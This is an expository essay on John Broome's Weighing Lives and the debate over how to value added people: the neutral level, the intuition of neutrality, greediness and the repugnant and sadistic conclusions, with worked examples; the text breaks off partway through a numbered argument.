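# John Broome's Weighing Lives and the value of future people

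## What does Weighing Lives set out to measure, and what is its answer?

*Weighing Lives* (Oxford University Press, 2004) is a book of moral philosophy by John Broome. In it, he sets out to measure the value of a distribution of wellbeing, meaning how good a world is given who lives in it, for how long, and how well their lives go. The book belongs to population ethics, the part of ethics that compares worlds containing different numbers of people. Broome calculates a world's value by subtracting a fixed amount from the goodness of each life that is ever lived and adding up the results. The fixed amount determines whether an extra person makes the world better or worse.

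Broome, born in 1947, came to the subject from economics. He took a doctorate in economics at MIT and was Professor of Economics at Bristol before holding chairs of philosophy at St Andrews and Oxford. His list of publications (2023) includes a 1978 paper, "Trying to value a life," which appeared when economists had only recently begun to include lives in cost-benefit calculations.

The omission in those calculations is easiest to see in road safety. Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, which restates much of the book's argument, asks what a country gains by making its roads safer. Some people escape an early death. Many of them have children who would never have existed had the parent died, and many of those children have families in turn. Economists who put a value on road safety count the extra life the survivors gain but ignore the descendants. Broome knew of no valuation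 that included them.

The omission is large. A woman of twenty-five who survives because of a crash barrier might gain fifty-five years. If she then has two children who each live to eighty, that adds another 160 years of life, not counting any grandchildren. Broome sees no demographic mechanism that would return the population to the size it would otherwise have had, so the effect does not fade. Hospitals face the same problem. Shin (2003), a report on Broome's lecture "Weighing Lives", describes a choice between treating the young and treating the old, where the young will presumably have more children afterwards. Leaving these people out would make sense if adding a person to the world were neither good nor bad in itself, but Broome argues that it is generally one or the other.

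### What the book assumes and what it leaves aside

*Weighing Lives* continues *Weighing Goods* (1991), in which Broome argued that, for a fixed group of people, the better distribution is the one with the greater total wellbeing. In his review, Garrett Cullity (2005) describes the sequel as extending that result outwards, to comparisons between groups made up of different people and then between groups of different sizes, and inwards, to how the good and bad times in one person's life combine into the value of the whole life. The population is timeless. It includes Julius Caesar, everyone now alive and everyone yet to be born, so killing a person shortens her life but does not remove her from the population.

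All of this treats wellbeing as a quantity, and Broome spends the first six chapters defending that. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, illustrates the kind of scale he needs with four lives at levels 10, 6, 5 and 3. On this scale, it is meaningful to say that the gap between the first two lives is twice the gap between the last two, but not that the life at 10 is twice as good as the life at 5, because the zero is a matter of choice, as it is on a Celsius thermometer.

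Broome also assumes that "better than" is transitive, meaning that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C. He holds that all comparatives, including "taller" and "heavier", work this way as a matter of logic. Cullity finds the argument convincing. Later arguments rely heavily on transitivity, since most of the problems in population ethics come from sets of three or four worlds that people want to rank in a circle.

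The book is about how amounts of wellbeing combine. It leaves open what wellbeing consists of, which might be pleasure, satisfied preferences, or a list of things such as health and friendship. Broome also sets aside goods other than human wellbeing. In *How to value a person's life*, Broome (2022) names the wellbeing of animals, the intrinsic value of nature, and any value that cultures or the human species have beyond their effects on people.

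The theory concerns only goodness. It ranks worlds but does not say which of them anyone ought to bring about. Vallentyne notes in *Broome on Moral Goodness and Population Ethics* that Broome commits himself only to the claim that the goodness of an action sometimes counts in favour of its being permissible and never counts against it. A reader who thinks that rights or promises can forbid the best outcome can still accept everything in the book.

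### From moments to lives to populations

In *The value of living longer*, Broome pictures a country as a stack of horizontal lines, one for each person. Each line carries a graph of that person's wellbeing from birth to death. Two obvious ways to find the overall value are to value the whole country at each moment and then combine the moments, and to value each life and then combine the lives.

Broome starts by valuing whole lives, because valuing a population moment by moment ignores how long each person lives. Two countries might each have exactly two people alive at any time, all equally well off, but people in one country live twice as long. The countries look the same at every moment, yet if longevity has value, they are not equally good.

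Broome proposes that a person's lifetime wellbeing is the sum of her temporal wellbeing over all the times she is alive. Temporal wellbeing is how well her life is going at a particular time, and its zero is the level at which it is neither better nor worse for her to go on living. Someone who lives eight decades, each worth 1, has a lifetime wellbeing of 8. Someone who lives four such decades, or eight decades worth ½ each, has a lifetime wellbeing of 4.

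For a fixed group of people, lifetime wellbeing adds up across persons too. Broome takes this result, the "interpersonal addition theorem", from *Weighing Goods*. The argument compares gambles, such as two that depend on a coin toss. In the first, heads gives Ann and Bob each a life at 10 and tails gives each a life at 0. In the second, heads gives Ann 10 and Bob 0, and tails does the reverse. Both gambles give each person an even chance of 10 or 0, so they are equally good for Ann and equally good for Bob. Suppose that prospects which are equally good for everyone are equally good overall, that a gamble is worth the average of its outcomes, and that Ann counts for as much as Bob. Then the outcome where Ann has 10 and Bob has 0 is exactly halfway in value between both having 0 and both having 10. Raising Ann from 0 to 10 therefore adds the same value whether Bob is at 0 or at 10, which is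 what it means for wellbeing to add up across persons.

An egalitarian will protest that the second gamble always leaves one person far below the other. Broome's answer in *Weighing Goods* was that if inequality is bad, it is bad for individual people, as an unfairness that they suffer. Bob's life beside a much luckier Ann is then really worse than 0, and the two gambles were never equally good for him in the first place. (In the 2022 lecture Broome takes what he considers the more practical course, and keeps fairness out of goodness as a separate consideration.)

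Vallentyne disputes the premises. Valuing a gamble at the average of its outcomes leaves no room for aversion to risk, and the argument also needs every pair of options to be comparable, which he doubts. He says Broome's case for adding fails without such conditions. He is right, but dropping them leaves a theory that doesn't rank many pairs of worlds. Vallentyne can accept that because he suspects that rather few things can be ranked by moral goodness anyway, though it may be harder to accept for someone who has to choose a road budget.

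So far the same people appear on both sides of every comparison. To compare populations of different sizes Broome needs one more number, the neutral level, written ν: the lifetime wellbeing at which adding a person makes the world neither better nor worse. His rule, the standardized total principle, is then

**value of a world = the sum, over everyone who ever lives, of (lifetime wellbeing − ν)**

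A life above ν adds to the total and a life below ν takes away from it.

In one possible world, X, three people each have a wellbeing of 8. In another, Y, the same three people have 8, 7 and 7, and there is a fourth person with 4.

- X = (8, 8, 8) scores 24 − 3ν.
- Y = (8, 7, 7, 4) scores 26 − 4ν.

| ν | X | Y | Better world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 26 | Y |
| 1 | 21 | 22 | Y |
| 2 | 18 | 18 | equally good |
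| 3 | 15 | 14 | X |

Y is better if ν is below 2, and X is better if ν is above 2. The same result follows without the totals. Moving from X to Y takes one unit from each of two people and adds a person who contributes 4 − ν, so Y is better when 4 − ν is more than 2.

Comparing the plain totals, 24 and 26, without subtracting ν would make the ranking depend on where the scale starts. If every life were scored three points lower, X would become (5, 5, 5) and Y would become (5, 4, 4, 1). The totals would then be 15 and 14, reversing the ranking although nobody's life had changed. Such a shift cancels out when both sides have the same number of people, but not when one has three and the other has four. Subtracting ν solves the problem because ν shifts with the scores. *The Standardized Total Principle* (2004), the chapter of the book that derives the rule, presents it as total utilitarianism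 "understood in the only way that makes good sense". Other writers call it critical-level utilitarianism.

The claim that a single ν applies in all circumstances is substantive, and Cullity counts four chapters (10 to 13) that argue for it. It rules out, for instance, the average view, on which the better world is the one with the higher average wellbeing. That view in effect sets the neutral level at other people's average wellbeing. In X that average is 8, so adding someone with a wellbeing of 7.9 would make the world worse. The average view also implies that whether a couple's child improves the world depends partly on how well people lived in Caesar's Rome. Broome holds instead that lives are separable, meaning that we can value a person's life independently of how well other people fare.

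### Worth continuing and worth adding

Broome distinguishes two meanings of "a life barely worth living", a phrase that the philosopher Derek Parfit made central to population ethics. It can mean a life that is only just worth continuing, or one that is only just worth adding to the world.

To judge whether a life is worth continuing, we compare a longer and a shorter version of it. If a woman's remaining years would all be at zero, dying now is exactly as good for her as living them. To judge whether her life is worth adding, we compare a world that contains her with a world in which she never exists. Broome does not think this comparison can be about what is good *for her*. Bykvist (2007), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ethically Neutral*, agrees that a person who never exists has no level of well-being, not even zero. Rabinowicz disagrees, and sees nothing strange in wishing, for a man's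 own sake, that he had never been born. But even Rabinowicz accepts that a life could be good for the person who leads it without making the world better.

So the two levels can differ without inconsistency. Suppose ν is 1 and someone lives eight decades, each worth 0.1. Each decade is worth living through, since its value is above zero. But the whole life is worth 0.8, which is below ν, so the world would have been better without it. Dying at forty would still be bad for her, because she would lose four decades worth living through, and it would also make the world worse by 0.4.

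The gap between the levels also determines how much it matters whether years of life go to one person or are split between several. Bykvist takes an example from the book with four periods of life, each worth 1. If one person lives all four, the total is 4 − ν. If two people live two periods each, it is 4 − 2ν. The two outcomes are equally good if ν is zero, and the single long life is better if ν is positive. On the total view, in the usual sense of the term, ν is the point where a life stops being worth living, which is zero on Broome's scale. Broome puts it higher and regards its exact position as vague.

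### Do moments add up to a life?

Adding wellbeing across the moments of a life has weaker support than adding it across people. In the 2022 lecture, Broome admits that the arguments he trusts for adding across people are much less convincing here, and he calls adding within a life a "default theory", something to hold until there is a good reason to depart from it. Alternatively, it may be better for a life to improve than to decline, or the ending may count for more than the middle. Simple addition leaves out both possibilities because order makes no difference to the total. Decades worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 add up to 10 in that order or in reverse.

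Cullity illustrates the point with Nelson Mandela, whose wellbeing was low while he was a prisoner on Robben Island. Yet Mandela's life as a whole was better, and better for him, because he triumphed over that adversity. If so, a period of low wellbeing made his life more valuable, and adding up his wellbeing at each moment cannot account for that.

Cullity finds a possible answer in the book. Broome suggests that when a long effort succeeds, its success may mean that the effort was good for the person at each time she was engaged in it. He calls this "backwards causation" of wellbeing. On this view, Mandela's years in prison were better for him at the time than they seemed, so adding up his wellbeing at each time gives the right total after all. Cullity finds it hard to believe that prison made Mandela better off while he was in it. His deeper worry is that the answer reverses the order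 of explanation, because we would first judge the whole life and then divide that judgement among its moments.

The worry is a good one, and Broome's own standards strengthen it. In *The value of living longer*, he considers people who want to divide the value of a long life among its separate moments. He objects that anyone can do this on paper, but it is pointless without independent reason to think the value really belongs to those moments, because one has to know the total before dividing it. Backwards causation may pass that test for a scientist absorbed in work that later succeeds, but for a man breaking stones in a prison quarry it looks much more like a division made only on paper.

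If Cullity is right, the rest of the theory still holds. The sum across people uses each person's lifetime wellbeing, however a life comes to have that value, and in his 2005 paper Broome assumes only that a life has an overall goodness. The consequences would be greater for health economists, who assume that years can simply be added when they use their standard unit, the quality-adjusted life year.

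## Why does Broome deny that adding a person is neutral?

Broome's formula has a single neutral level, so adding a person at any other level makes the world better or worse. This conflicts with an intuition that Broome says he shares. *The intuition of neutrality and consequentialist thinking* retells his example of a couple who stay childless because they think their own lives will go better that way. Many people think the couple do nothing wrong. They also think that the good life the child would have had gives the couple no reason to have the child, not even a weak reason that their own interests outweigh. In 1973 the philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that we are "in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Broome calls this the intuition of neutrality and thinks it is our most common intuition about population.

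The slogan is easy to attack if taken literally, because hardly anyone is neutral about adding a life full of suffering, and some people think an extremely good life improves the world. Broome takes seriously a version limited to the lives in between. On this version, an extra person makes the world neither better nor worse if her lifetime wellbeing falls within a wide range, called the neutral range, and her existence affects nobody else. The range may have no upper limit.

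Broome argues that overcrowding can't explain the intuition that adding a person is neutral. Each new person uses resources that others need, but so do people who are already alive, every year they go on living, yet we spend heavily on hospitals to keep them alive. He concludes that we don't count the wellbeing of an added person as a good.

### Do people really think this way?

The survey evidence suggests that fewer people accept Narveson's slogan than philosophers tend to assume. Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, asked 157 Americans to imagine a world of a million people whose lives were exactly neutral, at 0 on a happiness scale from −100 to +100. Participants then rated how the world would change if it contained one more person, from 1 (much worse) through 4 (equally good) to 7 (much better). In a second experiment, 369 people did the same for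 a world that was either empty or held ten billion people at 0. These were the average ratings:

| World before the addition | Person added at +100 | Person added at 0 | Person added at −100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One million people | 5.06 | 4.23 | 3.08 |
| Empty | 5.64 | 4.25 | 2.38 |
| Ten billion people | 4.74 | 4.04 | 3.14 |

Someone who is neutral about making happy people should answer 4 in the first column. The averages were clearly higher, and participants thought adding a happy person was about as good as adding an unhappy one was bad. They didn't seem to find the task meaningless. The second experiment let people say that a question made no sense or that they didn't know the answer, and the researchers excluded only seven people for doing so.

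A life at +100, which the instructions described as the "absolute best form of bliss imaginable", is a poor test of the intuition in its careful form. Broome allows that such a life may lie above the neutral range, so someone can rate adding it as an improvement and still hold that form of the intuition. To test it, researchers would need to ask about ordinary good lives, at +20 or +50 for example. An average of 4.74 could also come from a group in which many people answered 4. In another experiment in the same paper, about 400 people compared equally happy civilisations of different sizes. They preferred the larger one on average, but preferred one billion people to ten billion, even though the instructions ruled out overpopulation and shortages.

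Reinstein summarised two expert evaluations of the paper for The Unjournal, which commissions reviews of published research. One evaluator, Stijn Bruers, was only weakly confident that people reject neutrality, because he expected their answers to depend on which other populations they could choose. Reinstein searched for follow-up studies and found none.

An earlier survey supports the same conclusion as Caviola's. Spears (2020), in *The Asymmetry of population ethics*, described a couple deciding whether to have another child. Nearly 75% of respondents said that both the child's happiness and its suffering would be relevant to the decision, while 15% said that only the suffering would. Aaron (2022), in *Reply to Spears's 'The Asymmetry of Population Ethics'*, argues that confounding factors make the study invalid. It is hard to keep other considerations out of such a story. Respondents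 could have been thinking, for instance, of the joy a happy child usually brings its parents.

Broome's argument doesn't depend on the results of these surveys. He concludes that the intuition is false, and he says this conclusion would hold even if people did not have the intuition.

### Neutrality as equal goodness

The most natural way to read "neither better nor worse" is "equally good". Cullity illustrates Broome's objection to this reading with three worlds, where a dash marks someone who never exists:

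- A = (10, 10, 10, –)
- B = (10, 10, 10, 10)
- C = (10, 10, 10, 1)

Suppose that 1 and 10 are both in the neutral range. Then B is exactly as good as A, and A is exactly as good as C, so B must be exactly as good as C. But B and C contain the same four people, and B is better for one of them and worse for nobody. B is therefore better than C, which is a contradiction. The same contradiction arises with 10 and 9.9, so narrowing the range doesn't help. If neutral means equally good, there can be at most one neutral level.

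Roberts's conference draft *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?* (2025) keeps the equality but adds a condition. Adding happy people leaves the world exactly as good as before, provided that no available outcome is better for any of them. If A, B and C are all available, B meets this condition but C does not, because the fourth person has 1 in C and could have had 10 in B. So B is as good as A, C is worse than both, and the contradiction disappears.

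Roberts justifies the condition by holding that a loss counts against a world only if the person who suffers it exists in that world. The fourth person suffers a loss in both A, where she never exists, and C, where she gets nine units less than she could have had. Her loss in C therefore counts against C, but nothing counts against A. This fits the common view that people need not have children but must do well by any they have.

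On Roberts's view, the ranking of two worlds depends on what else is possible. If a couple can either stay childless or have a child who will live at level 1, Roberts's rule makes the two outcomes equally good. Suppose a doctor then invents a treatment that would raise the child to level 10. Having the child without the treatment is now worse than having no child, although the child's life and everyone else's would be the same as before the invention. This is plausible as a claim about what the couple may do, since they would now be failing a child they could have helped, but it is much harder to accept as a claim about which world is better. Broome wants to value a world by the lives in it, but on Roberts's view no fixed number can represent the value of C.

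The condition would also rarely hold in public policy. A road-safety law brings many people into existence, and almost any of them could be slightly better off under some other available policy, such as one that sent her a cheque. Roberts calls her condition very stringent and suggests a looser one that ignores morally unacceptable alternatives. But a transport ministry using it would have to decide which policies are morally acceptable before it could rank their outcomes.

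### Greedy neutrality

Most defenders of the intuition give up equality instead. Two options can be incommensurate, meaning that neither is better but they are not equally good. Broome takes the standard example from Jean-Paul Sartre, whose student had to choose between staying with his mother, who desperately needed him, and leaving France to join the Free French. Making the journey a little safer would improve the option of leaving without making it better than staying, so the two can't have been equally good. The same could be true of adding people, so that B is better than C while neither is better or worse than A.

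This avoids the contradiction, but Broome has another objection. Rabinowicz sets it out with a small population of Adam, Eve and possibly Cain:

- A = (3, 4, –)
- B = (3, 4, 1)
- C = (3, 3, 3)

Suppose 1 and 3 are both in the neutral range. B differs from A only by adding Cain at 1, so B is not worse than A. C is better than B, because Cain gains two units, Eve loses one, and all three end up equal. If A were better than C, A would also be better than B, which contradicts the first step. So C is not worse than A.

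But between A and C, Eve loses a unit, which is bad, and Cain comes into existence at a neutral level. A bad change combined with a neutral one ought to be bad overall. Instead, Cain's arrival cancels Eve's loss. Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy" because it cancels changes that matter, including gains. Going from (3, 1, –) to (3, 2, 1) makes Eve better off and adds Cain at a neutral level, yet by similar reasoning the result is not better.

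Broome worries mainly about large populations, not small examples like these, which may seem tolerable. He illustrates the worry with global warming. Writing in 2005, he expected it to kill hundreds of thousands of people a year with no end in sight, and tens of millions in total. These deaths will also change who is born, as road deaths do. So will the migration that warming forces, for instance from Bangladesh, where ten million people live within a metre of sea level. Broome doesn't predict whether the population will end up larger or smaller, but he expects the change in population to involve more people than the killing does, because such changes persist.

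We normally ignore this effect and call global warming bad because of the people it kills. If neutrality is greedy, we can't do that, because greediness grows with the number of people added or removed. Suppose the neutral range runs from 1 to 3. We could apply Broome's formula with ν set at each level in that range, and call one world better only if its value is higher at every level. A person added at 2 then contributes anything from +1 to −1, and a million such people contribute anything from plus a million to minus a million. If everyone else loses less than a million units in total, the result is therefore neither better nor worse. Broome concludes that global warming would probably be neither good nor bad. The same would be true of most changes in taxation, which also affect how many children people have, so there would be no point in working out their costs and benefits. He finds this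 absurd and gives up the intuition.

### What the greediness argument proves

Rabinowicz thinks that Broome confuses two meanings of "neutral". In the weaker sense, an addition is neutral if, taken by itself, it makes the world neither better nor worse. In the stronger sense, it leaves the world's value unchanged, so we can ignore it when we judge a larger change that includes it. Only the stronger sense rules out greediness. Incommensurate worlds do not have the same value, and we have no reason to expect the difference between them to stop mattering in later comparisons. Rabinowicz says that Broome introduces the intuition in the weaker sense and then rejects it for failing to meet the stronger one.

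Frick (2017) notes in *On the survival of humanity* that Broome later changed his definition of the intuition. In *Climate Matters* (2012), Broome defines it as the claim that if the added people are in the neutral range, whatever is better or worse for the existing people is correspondingly better or worse overall. This makes non-greediness part of the definition. Frick suspects that Broome was responding to Rabinowicz, and prefers the earlier wording because it does not settle the dispute in advance.

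The 2012 version is certainly false if betterness is transitive. We can see this by adding a fourth world, D = (3, 4½, 1), to the example. D is better than A for Adam and Eve together, since Eve gains half a unit and Adam loses nothing, while C is worse than A for them. By the 2012 definition, D is therefore better than A and A is better than C, so by transitivity D is better than C. But C and D contain the same three people, and in going from D to C, Eve loses one and a half units, Cain gains two, and everyone becomes equal, so C is better than D.

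A defender could refuse to trade Eve's loss against Cain's gain. Cullity has an example that involves no trade-off:

- F = (10, 1, –)
- G = (1, –, 10)
- H = (–, 10, 1)

Any two of the worlds F, G and H have exactly one person in common. If adding anyone else is neutral, so that we can ignore them, the comparison depends only on the person in both worlds. F is then better than G, G is better than H, and H is better than F. Worlds cannot be ranked in a circle, so we cannot always ignore people who exist in only one of the worlds being compared. This conclusion holds whether or not we add up wellbeing.

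None of this refutes the weaker intuition. Qizilbash, in *On Parity and the Intuition of Neutrality*, calls it the core intuition and says that its defenders never claimed more. Broome thinks that refuting part of the intuition refutes the whole. That seems wrong, since one can reasonably believe that a neutral range exists without believing that added people never affect a comparison. But the weaker intuition, which is the form Rabinowicz has saved, doesn't support the practice Broome was interested in. Economists leave descendants out of the value of road safety, and they can justify this only with the stronger intuition.

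Rabinowicz also questions whether the global warming example favours Broome. Broome thinks the neutral level, ν, is vague, and this vagueness can prevent a definite verdict that losses make a world worse, just as a neutral range can. Rabinowicz compares a world of two people at 30 and 40 with a world where those two and a hundred others all live at 3. If ν is 1, the larger world is better, with a value of 204 against 68. If ν is 3, it is worse, with a value of 0 against 64. If it is indeterminate which level is correct, it is also indeterminate which world is better. Broome admits something close to this about the climate. He writes that without the intuition of neutrality, we have no right to assume that global warming is bad just because it will kill millions, since its effects on population might be good enough to outweigh the deaths. So rejecting neutrality does not restore the confident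 verdict that global warming is bad, which Broome found it absurd to lose.

### Is incommensurateness a fudge?

Broome also complains that calling the worlds with and without the added person incommensurate looks like a "fudge". Sartre's student faced a clash between two different values, family and country, but adding a person involves no obvious clash. If people have value, one world has more of it than the other, so we need to explain why the two are hard to compare.

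Rabinowicz bases his explanation on a theory of value in which one thing is better than another if we are required to prefer it. If we are permitted to prefer either, the two are "on a par", which is one way of being incommensurate and doesn't require a clash of values. Suppose that one reasonable person thinks a life must be above 1 to be worth adding, and another sets the threshold at 3. In the example of Adam and Eve, the first prefers C to A, and the second prefers A to C. Rabinowicz sees no reason to call either of them mistaken, and thinks Broome is dogmatic to insist on a single correct ranking.

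According to Qizilbash, Broome replied that opposite preferences may be permissible in matters of taste but not in moral matters. Qizilbash answers that public morality may require some preferences but have no requirement about whether extra people exist. This position is coherent but doesn't fully answer the objection. Rabinowicz takes the neutral range as given and uses it to work out which preferences are permissible, so he hasn't explained why there is a range.

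Qizilbash prefers to compare an excellent French meal with an excellent Italian one. Neither is better, and a slight improvement to the French meal would not make it better than the Italian one, so the two are not exactly equal. They are roughly equal, and pleasure may be the only value involved. He suggests that, similarly, a world with an added person whose life is merely satisfactory is roughly equal to the world without that person. A significant improvement to the French meal would make it better than the Italian one, so by the same reasoning, adding a flourishing life would make the world better.

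Broome objects that this makes the neutral range narrow, when most people think it is wide. Qizilbash responds that a great variety of lives can count as merely satisfactory. On greediness, his hunch is that a neutral addition can never justify a significant sacrifice of other values. But he is not sure that his view should apply when the new people affect anyone else. If it doesn't, it has little bearing on policy, because new people nearly always affect someone else.

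Frick's explanation is that wellbeing is valuable only on condition that someone exists to have it. Similarly, it is good to keep a promise you have made, but that is no reason to make promises just to keep them. If Cain is going to exist, it matters that he has 3 rather than 1, but his having 3 is no reason to create him. The condition is that somebody exists, no matter who. Frick says that (5, –, 5) is better than (5, 3, –), even though the second person in each world is a different individual, because the people in the first world are better off.

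This accounts well for Cullity's first three worlds. B is better than C because the fourth person exists in both and does better in B, but we can't use the value of her wellbeing to rank either world against the one without her. It also helps explain greediness. Once Cain exists, his wellbeing counts as much as Eve's, so his gain can outweigh her loss when we compare C with B. Having granted that, we can't then treat him as making no difference. Frick accepts this consequence and rejects the demand that neutrality never be greedy.

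Broome suggests that the intuition may partly be about responsibility rather than goodness. The couple might make the world better by having a child and still do nothing wrong by staying childless. He thinks the same may hold for governments, which might then be entitled to ignore climate policy's effect on population size, however good or bad that effect is. This may be closer to what Narveson meant. Qizilbash quotes the sentence after the slogan, in which Narveson says he is neutral "as a public policy" and regards having children as a private decision.

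## Where does the neutral level lie, and does it avoid the repugnant conclusion?

If there is only one neutral level, Broome has to say roughly where it lies, and the best-known objection to theories like his depends on the answer. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined at least ten billion people, all with a very high quality of life. On the total view, some much larger population would be better, even though its members had lives barely worth living. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion.

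Suppose an excellent life scores 100 and the neutral level, ν, is 0. Ten billion excellent lives are worth a trillion, so just over a trillion lives at 1 are worth more. If ν is 10, each life at 1 makes the world worse by 9, and no number of them can outweigh the ten billion. But a life at 11 still adds 1, and the ten billion excellent lives are now worth 900 billion, so just over 900 billion lives at 11 are better. Wherever ν lies, enough lives slightly above it outweigh any number of excellent ones, though a higher ν means that the lives in the larger population are better.

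Broome accepts this result. With the neutral level ν well above zero, the lives in the larger population are barely worth adding but well worth continuing. Cullity suggests that a life may need to be highly satisfactory before it is worth adding. Bykvist does not find it very counterintuitive that a huge number of fairly good lives could be better than far fewer very good ones. Vallentyne says that Broome avoids the extreme forms of the repugnant conclusion but perhaps not all of them.

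Broome also has two reasons for distrusting our repugnance. The first, as Bykvist reports it, is that we have reason to find the conclusion repugnant only if we accept the intuition of neutrality. If ordinary lives add nothing to the world, a trillion of them can't make up for the loss of ten billion excellent ones. But Broome rejects that intuition, and by the definition of ν a life at 11 does add something.

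His other reason is that nobody has an intuitive grasp of tens of billions of people. In *Weighing Lives*, he compares moral philosophers to bridge builders. People who built with logs could judge a log by eye, but they had to calculate when they began to span broad rivers with steel and concrete. Moral philosophers depend on theory even more than engineers do, because nothing like a bridge collapse shows them when a theory is mistaken.

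This second reason is weaker than it looks, because the repugnant conclusion doesn't depend on large numbers. If ν is 0, 101 people at level 1 are better than one person at level 100, and anyone can picture 101 people. The argument is also in tension with Broome's case against greedy neutrality, which uses an intuition about very large numbers. He found it absurd that a change in population could cancel out tens of millions of deaths from global warming.

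### The price of a high neutral level

A high ν has troubling implications for lives below the neutral level. Suppose again that ν is 10. Adding one person at −100, whose life is full of terrible suffering, makes the world worse by 110. Adding 111 people at 9 makes it worse by 111, because each falls short of ν by 1. It is therefore worse to add 111 people whose lives are worth living than to add one person in agony.

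This is an instance of what Cullity calls the "negative repugnant conclusion": for any number of people suffering atrociously, it would be worse to have some larger number living slightly below the neutral level. This follows wherever ν lies. If ν is 0, the larger group is at −1, so their lives are at least slightly bad for them. If ν is above zero, their lives can be good for them, and adding miserable lives can then be better than adding a larger number of lives worth living. Bykvist credits this "sadistic conclusion" to the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius.

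| ν | A population better than ten billion people at 100 | An addition worse than one person at −100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | just over 1 trillion people at 1 | 101 people at −1 |
| 10 | just over 900 billion people at 11 | 111 people at 9 |
| 50 | just over 500 billion people at 51 | 151 people at 49 |

The middle column becomes easier to accept as ν rises, and the last column becomes harder.

A life at 9 could be happy but short. Broome's default theory adds up wellbeing over the years of a life, so if an excellent life of eighty years scores 100, an equally happy childhood that ended at seven would score about 9. With the neutral level ν at 10, the theory implies that the world would have been slightly better if that child had never existed.

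### Should ν be zero?

Bykvist advises Broome to "be less sadistic". He would set ν at the level of a life that is neutral for the person who lives it, accepting the repugnant conclusion in its original form and so avoiding the sadistic conclusion. Broome doubts that the idea of a neutral life is useful, since we can't compare a person's life with her never existing. Bykvist replies that Broome has already supplied what we need to define a neutral life without that comparison. A life is constantly neutral if, at every moment, going on is exactly as good for the person as stopping. A life is neutral for her if it is as good for her as a constantly neutral one, and good for her if it is better. Bykvist thinks that a utilitarian especially should care whether a new life would be good or bad for the person living it.

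Bykvist finds two arguments in the book for a positive ν. In one, Broome asks us to imagine a whole life at zero. Such a life is never better than dying, and Broome suggests it is perhaps as bad as a life spent entirely in a coma. He says it would very plausibly be better if such a life never started.

Bykvist asks what is bad about the coma. It can't be bad for the person, because then her life would be below zero. Elsewhere Broome suggests that the life is meaningless, but on his theory, a world's value depends only on the wellbeing in it, and we can't tell from a wellbeing score whether a life is meaningless. A woman struggling at something worthwhile could also score zero at every moment, if her weariness exactly balanced her satisfaction.

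Broome could answer that he only needs to be right that the life in a coma makes the world worse, not to explain why. But his formula gives that life the same value as the struggling woman's, so anyone who thinks her life doesn't make the world worse has no reason to raise ν to account for the life in a coma.

The other argument is about longevity. Broome describes a couple who can either extend their child's life or have a new baby. Most people think the couple should obviously save the child. A positive ν helps explain this, because it favours giving a fixed number of good years to fewer people.

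Bykvist thinks the intuition has other sources. If the couple let their child die, the child is worse off, but a baby they never conceive is not made worse off. Parents also have special duties to the children they already have. Neither point concerns the value of long lives as such, which would apply equally to two possible people in the distant future.

Bykvist also argues that ν would have to be very high to give the right answer. Suppose the child will have a life at 100 with treatment and 50 without it, and the new baby would have a life at 100. Treating the child gives 100 − ν. Letting the child die and having the baby gives 150 − 2ν. Treatment is better only if ν is above 50, and the bottom row of the table shows the consequences of setting ν that high. This is a strong objection, since a lower ν gives the wrong answer in the case that was meant to support it.

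Rabinowicz, who defends a neutral range, also feels pressure to start it at zero. He finds it rather implausible that a life could be good for its owner but bad for the world.

In *Neutrality and Pleasure* (2007), Roger Crisp argues that Broome could simplify his theory further by denying neutrality and accepting hedonism, the view that a person's wellbeing consists only of pleasure and the absence of pain. Hedonism offers a natural zero, the point where pleasure and pain balance. A life in a coma contains neither, so a hedonist would struggle to say why it makes the world worse. But Broome's theory would then depend on a disputed account of wellbeing, although he designed it to work with any.

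### A vague neutral level

Broome holds that ν is vague, so he doesn't choose a row of the table. He thinks there is one neutral level, but its exact position within some zone is indeterminate. On this view, a claim is definitely true if it holds wherever in the zone we place ν, and indeterminate if it holds for only some placements.

Suppose the zone runs from 0 to 20. If ν is 10, enough people at 11 are better than ten billion people at 100. If ν is 20, no number of people at 11 is better. It is therefore indeterminate whether a vast population at 11 is better. The repugnant conclusion definitely follows only for lives above 20, which may be fairly good. The sadistic conclusion weakens in the same way. Adding 111 people at 9 is worse than adding one person at −100 if ν is 10, but if ν is 0, the 111 people make the world better by 999. Adding enough people is definitely worse than adding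 the one person in agony only if their lives are below 0.

This helps, though perhaps less than Broome would like, because someone who thinks the sadistic conclusion is plainly false will not be satisfied to hear that it is indeterminate.

Broome also differs from the economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson in treating the neutral level, ν, as vague. Their "critical-level utilitarianism" has the same formula but gives ν, which they call the critical level, a precise value. If that level is 10, adding a person at 9.9 definitely makes the world worse and adding one at 10.1 definitely makes it better. They must also accept either the original repugnant conclusion, by setting the level at zero, or the sadistic conclusion, by setting it higher. As Rabinowicz explains, Broome's vague level partly avoids this choice.

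But a vague level is greedy too, as Rabinowicz's comparison of two people with 102 showed. Cullity gives a starker example, with a zone from 0 to 10:

- D = (10, 10, 5, 5)
- E = (10, 10, 1, –)

We can't say that D is definitely better than E, though it looks clearly better because the third person gains four units, nobody loses anything, and both the total and the average are higher. If ν is 0, D scores 30 and E scores 21, so D is better. If ν is 10, D scores −10 and E scores −9, so E is better. At that level, adding the fourth person lowers D's score by more than the third person's gain raises it.

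The ranking changes only when ν is above 9, so a zone that stopped at 8 would give the right answer here. But Cullity points out that a similar example exists for any zone, however narrow. If ν lies between 4 and 5, for instance, we can compare (10, 10, 4.5, 4.5) with (10, 10, 4.1, –). The first is better by 0.9 if ν is 4 and worse by 0.1 if ν is 5.

Broome admits all this. He wants a zone wide enough to soften the repugnant and negative repugnant conclusions but narrow enough to keep greediness tolerable, and he expects any such compromise to be somewhat counterintuitive. He does have one defence that defenders of neutrality lacked. He claims only that the addition's value is indeterminate, not that it is neutral, and it is less surprising that an addition of indeterminate value makes the value of the whole indeterminate.

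### Why vagueness and not incommensurateness?

If both accounts are greedy, a defender of the neutral range may wonder why Broome prefers vagueness. He argues in the book that vagueness at the edges of the range leaves no room for incommensurateness in the middle. Suppose that 5 is definitely inside the neutral range and that the upper edge is around 10, so that it is indeterminate whether 10 is inside. The argument compares three worlds, one without Cain, one with Cain at 5 and one with Cain at 10.

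1. The world without Cain is definitely not better than the world with Cain at 5, because 5 is in the neutral range.
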